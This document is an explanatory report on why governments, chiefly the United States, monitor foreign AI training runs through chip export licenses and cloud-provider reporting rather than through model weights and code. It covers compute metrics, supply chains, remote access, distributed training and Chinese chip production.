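# Reporting foreign AI training runs: why governments regulate chips and cloud providers rather than models and code

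## Training runs, rented chips and the rules that reach them

A company that trains a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Governments that want to know about such training abroad, above all the United States, mainly regulate those chips and the firms that sell them or rent them out, and regulate models and code much less. Since 2021, American presidents, the Commerce Department and members of Congress have produced orders, rules and bills for this purpose, some of which the government has since withdrawn.

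### What happens in a training run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the program turns an input, such as a question, into an output. At the start the weights are random, and so is the output. Training software then gives the model a stretch of text with the next word fragment, or token, hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The chips calculate the error in this prediction and whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it, then move each weight slightly in that direction. In the simplest version, the new weight is w − η · ∂L/∂w, where w is the old weight, L the measure of error and η a small step size. A training run repeats these steps on batch after batch of text until the developer has a finished model.

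A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep it on their own servers.

### Measuring a run and measuring a chip

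The size of a training run is the amount of arithmetic it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token of training text, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the weights. A model of 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

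Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A real run can use perhaps 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, the example above would take about 500 years on one H100 and 18 days on ten thousand.

Memory limits also force developers to use many chips. Training keeps several working numbers for each weight, typically 16 bytes in all, so the example model occupies about 1.1 terabytes during training, far more than the 80 gigabytes an H100 holds. Developers split the model and the text across chips, which then have to exchange results at nearly every step. Because a slow connection delays the whole group, developers use dense clusters with very fast internal networks. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, Sandler,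 Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a U.S. chip rule of January 2025, describes large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models.

American export rules rate chips by a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review (2026) defines TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate contains one multiplication and one addition. The H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second by this count, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its rating stays the same because the bit length is halved. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data center chip under the 2023 controls, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting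 China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the covered chips in a group. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips, each rated at about 36,000, has an aggregate TPP of about 2,592,000.

FLOP measures the size of a training run, while TPP measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. The same cluster might carry out one huge training run, a hundred small ones, or none at all because it is used all year to answer users' questions with a finished model. Calculating the size of a run from TPP also requires the number of hours and the share of peak speed in use. A firm that rents out chips knows the hours it has billed, so it can at least calculate an upper limit.

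### From the chip designer to the customer

A developer in Beijing that cannot lawfully buy the chips for the run in the example can try to rent them in another country and use them over a network, which the rules call remote access. Restricted-country companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how such companies have rented capacity in data centers abroad, including in Southeast Asia. National Law Review links this practice to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced American chips, but notes that smugglers probably took a share of the shipments. In the example, the developer rents chips located in Malaysia through a reseller in Singapore.

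The chain begins with a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which holds the design and writes much of the software that makes the chip usable. The designer knows its direct buyers but ordinarily sees little of what happens after the sale. That has begun to change. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced that specialist cloud firms outside the United States must adopt software that can track the location of its processors for government audits, though a chip's location does not identify the person using it.

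Most chip designers own no factories. A foundry makes their chips, usually in Taiwan for the most advanced ones, and another company may package and test them. These manufacturers know whose design they are producing and in what quantity, but they ordinarily have no reason to know who will use the chips for training or what they will train. A server seller then mounts the chips in machines, often eight to a server, and ships them. The seller knows the buyer, the quantity and the delivery address, and is often the legal exporter.

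A data center operator in Malaysia supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connections. It can count racks and read the power meter, but if the servers belong to a tenant, the operator may not know who the tenant's customers are. In this example, the tenant is a cloud provider that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means it rents out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The provider has billing records and knows how many chips each account uses and for how long. The code, training text and weights belong to the customer, and the provider does not ordinarily inspect them.

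The reseller in Singapore has bought a block of this capacity. It has the contract with the Beijing developer, while the cloud provider may see only an account in the reseller's name. "Know your customer" (KYC) checks, a term from banking, establish who a customer is and who owns it, but here they can easily identify the reseller and miss the developer. The developer knows everything of interest about the run: its purpose, planned size, data and results. When the run ends, the developer downloads the weights without any chip having entered China.

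One firm may fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, designs chips, runs data centers and rents out capacity. The term "compute provider" covers operators, cloud providers and resellers, all of which give others the use of chips. "Compute" means the processing capacity, or the amount of calculation, used to train or run a model. Firms further along the chain tend to know more about the training and less about where the hardware came from. A government that wants all this information has to get it from several companies, often in several countries.

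### Export licenses and duties to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, has most of the American government's power over this chain. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what goods, software and technology need an export license. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the regulations cover everything in the United States, American items wherever they are, and certain foreign goods that contain enough American content or are the direct product of American technology. The last category can include a chip from a Taiwanese foundry. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how a product that has no American parts and never enters the country can fall under U.S. rules because its maker used American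 design software or equipment.

The regulations define a license as authority that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues for an export, a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or another regulated activity. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some transactions qualify for a license exception, which permits them under stated conditions without an application. Otherwise the seller applies, and officials decide under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues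 (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but none had shipped as of that month.

A reporting duty lets the parties go ahead as long as they tell the government certain facts. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024, under which U.S. cloud providers would have had to report large training runs by foreign customers. Reports can also be a condition of a license. Under the January 2026 rule, a seller applying to ship H200-class chips to China must list the remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. By contrast, the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

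Whether the government requires export licenses or reports from cloud providers affects which training runs it learns about. A license application comes when chips change hands, which may be years before a training run and before anyone has planned it. Export licenses also apply only to exports. National Law Review points out that chips in a data center inside the United States have not left the country, so the text of the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover a foreign company that rents them there. A reporting duty on American cloud providers would cover that company's use of the chips.

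### Why governments care about foreign runs

American officials most often give military use as the reason. In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also argued that China seeks such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Cyberattacks are a related worry. Latham & Watkins note that the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, names the training of models capable of offensive cyber operations.

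Another aim is to stay ahead, whatever a particular model is used for. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in chips, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. He said the goal a few years earlier had been a lead of a couple of generations.

Governments also want warning of dangerous capabilities. They can order their own developers to disclose what a new model can do, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did for the largest models in 2023. They cannot require this of a developer abroad, and the firm that rents it chips may be the only party they can regulate. A report from that firm may be enough for early warning, and withholding the chips may even leave the government with less warning if the developer moves to a supplier that does not report to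 the US government. A government that wants to preserve a lead has to withhold chips, because a report that the run is under way comes too late.

### The instruments and where they stand

The American instruments differ in legal force. The executive orders discussed here mostly instructed the Commerce Department to write rules. A proposed rule does not bind companies until the agency issues a final version. An interim final rule binds from its effective date, although the agency still takes comments and may amend it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the end of the comment period for the November 2026 rule. Guidance explains how an agency interprets existing rules. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three such documents from May 2025, one of them on chips used to train AI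 models.

The Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rescission two days before companies had to start complying (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal came eighteen months later, with the November 2026 rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

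The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. Similar language may become law through the annual defense bill. In early December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, to the defense bill. That bill still awaited its final votes.

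| Date | Instrument | Subject | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2021 | Executive Order 13984 | Identity checks on foreign customers of U.S. IaaS providers | In force; no revocation known |
| October 7, 2022 | First chip controls | Licenses for advanced chips and supercomputer items bound for China | In force, as amended |
| October 17, 2023 | Revised chip controls | Broader chip definitions and more countries | In force since November 17, 2023, as amended |
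| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | AI safety, including an instruction to propose reports of foreign training runs | Repealed January 20, 2025 |
| January 29, 2024 | The 2024 proposal | Customer checks and reports of foreign training runs by U.S. IaaS providers | Proposed; no final rule known |
| January 15, 2025 | Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and closed model weights | Never enforced; repealed November 19, 2026 |
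| May 13, 2025 | BIS guidance | AI training, diversion of chips, Chinese advanced chips | Guidance only; no withdrawal known |
| January 12, 2026 (House vote) | Remote Access Security Act | Authority for BIS to control remote access | Proposed; passed the House only |
| January 15, 2026 | January 2026 chip rule | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | In force |
| June 26, 2026 | Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud providers | Proposed; no vote known |
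| November 19, 2026 | The November 2026 rule | Licenses for chips bound for data centers that serve restricted-country companies | In force as an interim final rule |

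## The case for regulating chips: can they be seen, counted and withheld?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for regulating AI through its hardware. Its 19 authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. They argue that developing the most capable models takes large amounts of specialized hardware, that outsiders can detect this hardware and regulators can measure it, that its holder can deny it to others, and that very few companies make it. A government can therefore use the hardware to learn who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets to do so, and to enforce rules. The paper does not recommend particular policies, and its authors disagree about which would be desirable.

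The paper rates compute against the other inputs to training and against the finished model:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

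These ratings are judgments, and conditions have changed since early 2024. Compute is still easy to count. Observers can still find the largest sites, but finding them is becoming less useful as new methods allow training across several smaller sites. A few companies still dominate the supply chain outside China, but Chinese firms are building a weaker one of their own, which limits what the United States can withhold.

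### How much hardware the leading models need

In the data that Sastry and colleagues used, the compute behind notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more money on more chips. The trend has continued. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the number of chips needed to match the rated speed of one H100.) OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest to serve users.

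The premise is weaker for specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a sixtieth as many as the 70-billion-weight example above. Modifying a finished model can take even less computing. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. A rule aimed at large clusters does not cover work on this scale, and Sastry and colleagues accept that such work needs other policies.

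Algorithms also improve, so each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Sastry and colleagues reply that the largest developers can use the same improvements. As long as more compute still produces better models, those developers will stay ahead, and there will be few of them. This is a good answer for a government that wants to know who is at the frontier, but less help to one worried about a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen. If that capability requires a huge cluster today but only a modest one in a few years, watching huge clusters gives the government some warning but no lasting control.

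### Finding a cluster from outside

Hardware is detectable if outsiders can find it without the owner's help. AI clusters are easy to find because they are large and use a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 of the chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Large data centers can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and their builders need permits and a connection to the power grid.

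Outsiders can estimate a data center's computing capacity even in China. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI used satellite images, a model of the power drawn by cooling equipment, and company disclosures to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. That is about eight times the size of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example.

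Smaller or deliberately hidden sites are harder to detect. An operator can put AI chips underground, inside a factory, or in an ordinary data center. Seeing a large data center isn't enough to show that it is used for AI, since most mainly contain general-purpose computers. The U.S. Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because its data cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

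A satellite image also cannot show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, or who is using them. Customers rent many of these systems remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. Detection shows a government where a large training run could happen, but the government needs someone with access to the site or its records to find out whether one did.

### Training across many sites

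Sastry and colleagues warned that detection would become harder if developers could split a run among many smaller data centers. Splitting a run is difficult with conventional training. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists three things that conventional training relies on: a fast internal network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that the operator owns. The network is usually the main obstacle.

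Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-weight model on 10,000 H100s, spread evenly over ten sites with one-gigabit-per-second connections. Each site needs only about 1.3 megawatts for its servers. The chips take less than two seconds to process a training step on 16 million tokens. The sites then have to exchange a two-byte correction for every weight, or 140 gigabytes in total. This takes at least 19 minutes, so the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

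Newer methods let each site take many steps alone and then exchange only the total change. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips in the example compute for about 14 minutes and then wait 19. If the developer also compresses the change to a tenth of its size, the wait falls to about two minutes, or 12 percent of the total time. Computing while the data travels shortens the wait further. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and compression discards some information, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

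Another approach gives each site a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results from one site to the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which reviews this literature, points out that communication becomes a smaller part of the work as models grow. This is because doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the amount of data a site has to send on.

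Researchers have used such methods on increasingly large models. An early volunteer project used consumer hardware to complete in 22 days a run that would have taken a single server with eight older Nvidia chips more than three months. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained on four servers with ordinary network links of 13 gigabits per second. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-weight model over a connection of one gigabit per second. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), participants who needed no prior approval trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet, with results that the paper calls competitive with models of similar size from conventional clusters. The paper acknowledges that the models it compares differed in their training text and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slow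 connections.

These models are large, but training compute also depends on how much data a model is trained on. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had 10 billion weights and was trained on one trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, its training took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1 percent of the example run. A 72-billion-weight model would have to train on nearly 15 trillion tokens to match the example, and the leading developers' runs are larger still.

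A developer trying to avoid notice would probably find it more practical to spread training across ten rented server rooms with good connections than across thousands of volunteers' computers. Some legal definitions would not have covered this arrangement. Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster was reportable only if it was in a single data center, had internal connections above 100 gigabits per second, and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A developer could have split a cluster of any size into parts that each fell below the limit.

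A training run split across ten small sites needs at least as many chips as a run at one large site, and whoever sells or rents out those chips can keep a record of the customer. Distributed training therefore weakens monitoring by satellite more than monitoring through sales and billing records. However, each provider may see only a tenth of the run, so a regulator would have to combine reports from several companies and recognize that the accounts belong to one developer.

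### Who can withhold a chip

Chips are excludable, which means their holder can keep other people from using them. They are also rivalrous, which means no one else can use the capacity that one customer is using. Published algorithms have neither property, since any number of people can copy them at almost no cost.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer by closing the account or, in the extreme case, unplugging the machine. Even hackers who break into a cluster lose access once the operator notices and removes them.

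The chips in the Malaysian data center are harder to withhold. The operator and its tenant physically possess them and can exclude users, but the U.S. government cannot do so directly. It can refuse a license before the chips leave. Afterward it can threaten the holder with penalties or the loss of future supplies, but it cannot ordinarily switch the chips off. Smuggled chips are further out of reach. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Once the developer in Beijing has downloaded its weights, it keeps that model, and cutting off its access to the chips in Malaysia can only prevent the next run.

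So chips are "excludable" in the sense that whoever holds them can deny a user access. A government can exclude that user only to the extent that it controls the company holding the chips.

### What a count of chips measures

Compute is quantifiable, meaning that regulators can measure, report and verify it in units that are the same for every company. Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 158 million, and an inspector can check the figure by counting servers. Talent has no comparable unit. Sastry and colleagues mention citation counts as one way to compare scientists, but these vary by field and favor older researchers.

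Comparing different chips is less exact. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, almost seven times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but its memory delivers data only twice as fast. For work that depends mainly on memory speed, such as generating long answers, its advantage may be closer to twofold than sevenfold. But Nvidia's better software lets customers use more of the rated speed. TPP measures rated speed, which is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness. That is acceptable for a legal threshold, because companies have to be able to calculate the number in advance.

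National totals are even rougher. Epoch AI's import data suggest that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72 percent in the United States. In Epoch's separate list of known clusters, China had 15 percent of total performance in May 2025. The two datasets cover different periods and hardware. Both support the conclusion that most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but neither is precise enough to verify a treaty.

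### How few companies make the chips

The last property is supply chain concentration. A few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, and new competitors need years to enter. Regulators have fewer companies to deal with, so chips are also easier to track, count and withhold.

Among chip designers, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most developers use for AI, according to Sastry and colleagues. That figure overstates Nvidia's position today if one includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI counts five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

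Manufacturing is more concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips made with 10-nanometer or more advanced processes, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia still depends on TSMC, which makes its 2026 generation of chips and will make the one planned for 2028. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and developing them took decades.

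High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, is another bottleneck. In 2026, its supply limits how many AI chips China can make. Sastry and colleagues did not list it separately among the concentrated steps.

Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated since the paper came out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

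### China's own chips

American control over this supply chain constrains only developers that need it. Sastry and colleagues warned that export controls would encourage China to build a supply chain free of U.S. involvement, and China has made progress toward one. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000. Nvidia's share was 55 percent, compared with the 95 percent it claimed before the controls.

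Counting chips overstates how much computing power China produces, because its chips are slower. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, those totals are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

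The concentrated steps explain much of this gap. Export controls keep ASML's best machines from SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. SMIC's current process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the one Nvidia uses. Memory is the more immediate problem. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory.

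SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, is more optimistic about Huawei. It calculated that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because a processor also needs memory to be a finished AI chip. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them.

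These comparisons help in judging whether China's AI industry as a whole can match America's, but they are much less useful for judging whether a Chinese company can train one powerful model without American chips. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output equals 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s. The practical figure is lower because half of the chips are designed for processing users' requests, but there are easily enough for several large training runs.

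For Chinese chips, software has been a bigger obstacle than numbers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

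If Meituan's claim is true, a very large training run has already taken place that no American company was in a position to know about. Concentration still lets the United States slow China down, but it is becoming less useful for learning about Chinese training runs. Stricter controls may speed up that decline by giving developers a reason to make the Chinese chips work.

### From chips to compute providers

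The argument so far supports regulating hardware, which a government could do entirely through sellers and export licenses. Asking compute providers to watch their customers needs further justification. A seller learns little about how chips are used after delivery, but a provider already meters its customers' use for billing and can cut off service mid-run.

Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud providers verify customers' identities and report very large uses of compute to regulators. They compare this to how authorities deal with illegal online drug markets. The operators are often anonymous, so authorities have the hosting company shut the site down. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, and covers security, record keeping, identity checks, classifying what customers run, and accounting for the compute they use.

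Even the richest developers commonly rent their hardware. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

There are few cloud providers, though more than the usual market figures suggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67 percent of what companies worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which used data from Synergy Research Group. Their share was 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). But this spending covers everything companies put in the cloud, including websites and databases.

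New companies that rent out AI chips are growing fast. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in about two years, and lists Crusoe and Nebius among the fastest-growing providers. A reseller like the one in Singapore may be too small to appear in such rankings. A duty that covered only the three largest providers would leave out the companies that a developer avoiding attention would most likely use.

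Reporting by the chips' owner gives the government no independent check when the owner is also the developer. Google DeepMind trains its models on hardware that belongs to its parent company, and Meta's AI lab mostly does the same. A report from Google's data centers about Google's own training run is therefore a report by the developer. The U.S. government can regulate Google directly instead, but not Huawei, which designs and owns the chips at Horinger.

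Some firms both supply computing capacity and train their own AI models. SpaceX built data centers for its own AI lab and now rents part of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. It would be able to observe Anthropic's training as an outsider, but no outsider would be observing SpaceX's own training.

Providers also have a reason to be lenient, since customers that train large models pay large bills. Sastry and colleagues raise this problem for schemes that let providers decide who may use large amounts of compute. They suggest, as one alternative, that regulators set the rules and providers handle only the technical enforcement. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but regulators would still depend on providers to notice and report what their customers do.

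### Costs to harmless users and the concentration of power

Most large users of AI chips are not training frontier models. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that 90 percent of its machine learning work was running finished models, and the top AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If reporting rules applied to everyone with many chips, governments would mostly collect information about ordinary businesses. The reports could expose trade secrets, and a government database of who trains what would be an attractive target for spies.

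Sastry and colleagues respond that rules should exclude consumer chips and small-scale use. They cite the threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ operations, and say that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million, which only large companies can afford. But their footnote calculates the price of a run the size of GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same prices and efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would cost more than $500 million, which strengthens their example.

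If the threshold is fixed, the rule will cover more companies over time, even if they do nothing more dangerous. Computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, so the $500 million run would cost about $125 million after four or five years. The paper therefore recommends that regulators revisit the controls periodically. Raising the threshold keeps ordinary businesses out, but it also exempts runs that the government once considered large enough to worry about.

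A high threshold does little to prevent the concentration of power. A government that can decide who gets large amounts of compute could use this power against critics or to favor well-connected companies, and large firms may try to shape the rules to keep out competitors. To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural safeguards, and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Such safeguards depend on courts and legislatures being willing to enforce them against the government.

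The danger also depends on the type of rule. A duty to report gives officials information they might misuse or leak, while a licensing system lets them stop a project. Both give large providers a new role. If SpaceX had to examine Anthropic's workloads closely enough to identify a training run, it could learn a lot about a direct competitor. A rule that required only the customer's identity and the chip-hours on its bill would add little to what SpaceX already knows.

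## Why model weights and code are harder to control

A training run produces a single file of model weights. Weights, code and training methods do much worse than chips on the four tests of detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentrated supply, so a government that missed the run would find the file harder to control than the chips used to train it.

### A file compared with a cluster

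The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, in December 2024. At one byte per weight, the model fits in a 671-gigabyte file. A connection of one gigabit per second can copy that file in about an hour and a half, and the sender still has the original.

The smallest cluster that exceeds the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule has 758 H100 chips. It needs 95 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 12 tonnes and draw about a megawatt before cooling. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months to train the model, while the file containing its weights takes 90 minutes to copy.

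The copying is also hard to detect. An encrypted transfer of weights looks much like a company backup to a network operator, and a courier can carry the weights on a drive without using the network.

A developer can control who uses a model as long as every copy of the weights stays on its own servers, but a single leak can end that control permanently. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for public download. Any number of people can use a stolen file, whereas only one thief can use a stolen chip, and the chip's owner can tell that it is missing.

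File size and the number of weights are poor measures of a model's capability. Storing V3 at half a byte per weight halves the file but changes the answers only slightly, and a new model can outperform an older one several times its size. Laws therefore tend to use the number of operations in the training run, which depends on both the number of weights and the amount of training text. An inspector who has only the file can count the weights but can't tell how much text the developer trained them on without records from the developer or the compute provider.

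Few companies can produce a leading model, so supply is concentrated at first. After publication, anyone with a copy can supply it to others.

A copied model still needs chips to run. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 doesn't quite fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory in an eight-chip H100 server, so a user needs either two servers or a smaller version of the model file. A laboratory or a criminal group could get that many chips despite strict export controls. A company that wanted to serve millions of people would need thousands, so even if chip controls fail to prevent a developer from building a model, they can limit how widely the developer sells it.

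Code and training methods are even harder to contain. A training program for a small language model fits in a few hundred lines, and developers publish much of the software for large runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, argued that the weights are the valuable part because model designs and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. The leading companies keep some methods secret, but an engineer who changes jobs can carry them in memory.

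### The exclusion for published software

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to most published technology and software. Under section 734.7, unclassified material counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example when it is posted on a public website.

This exclusion covers research papers, public training code and open-weight models. A developer in California can post a model's weights without a license even though people in Beijing can download them. If the developer instead kept the model closed and sent the weights to one company in Beijing, that would be an export under the EAR, and the developer would have to check whether it needed a license.

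Some open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's Llama licenses, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta released these models worldwide, and the government is not known to have objected, although one could argue that a model with such a condition is not available "without restrictions".

The exclusion is part of a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it without a new law, as it has done before with encryption.

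### What happened to the encryption controls

Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, under the same rules as missiles. Companies could fairly easily export programs with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

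Stronger programs left the country anyway. Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The department usually didn't require licenses for published software, but it continued to require them for encryption software. That exception led to a constitutional dispute over whether the government could make programmers get permission before posting code.

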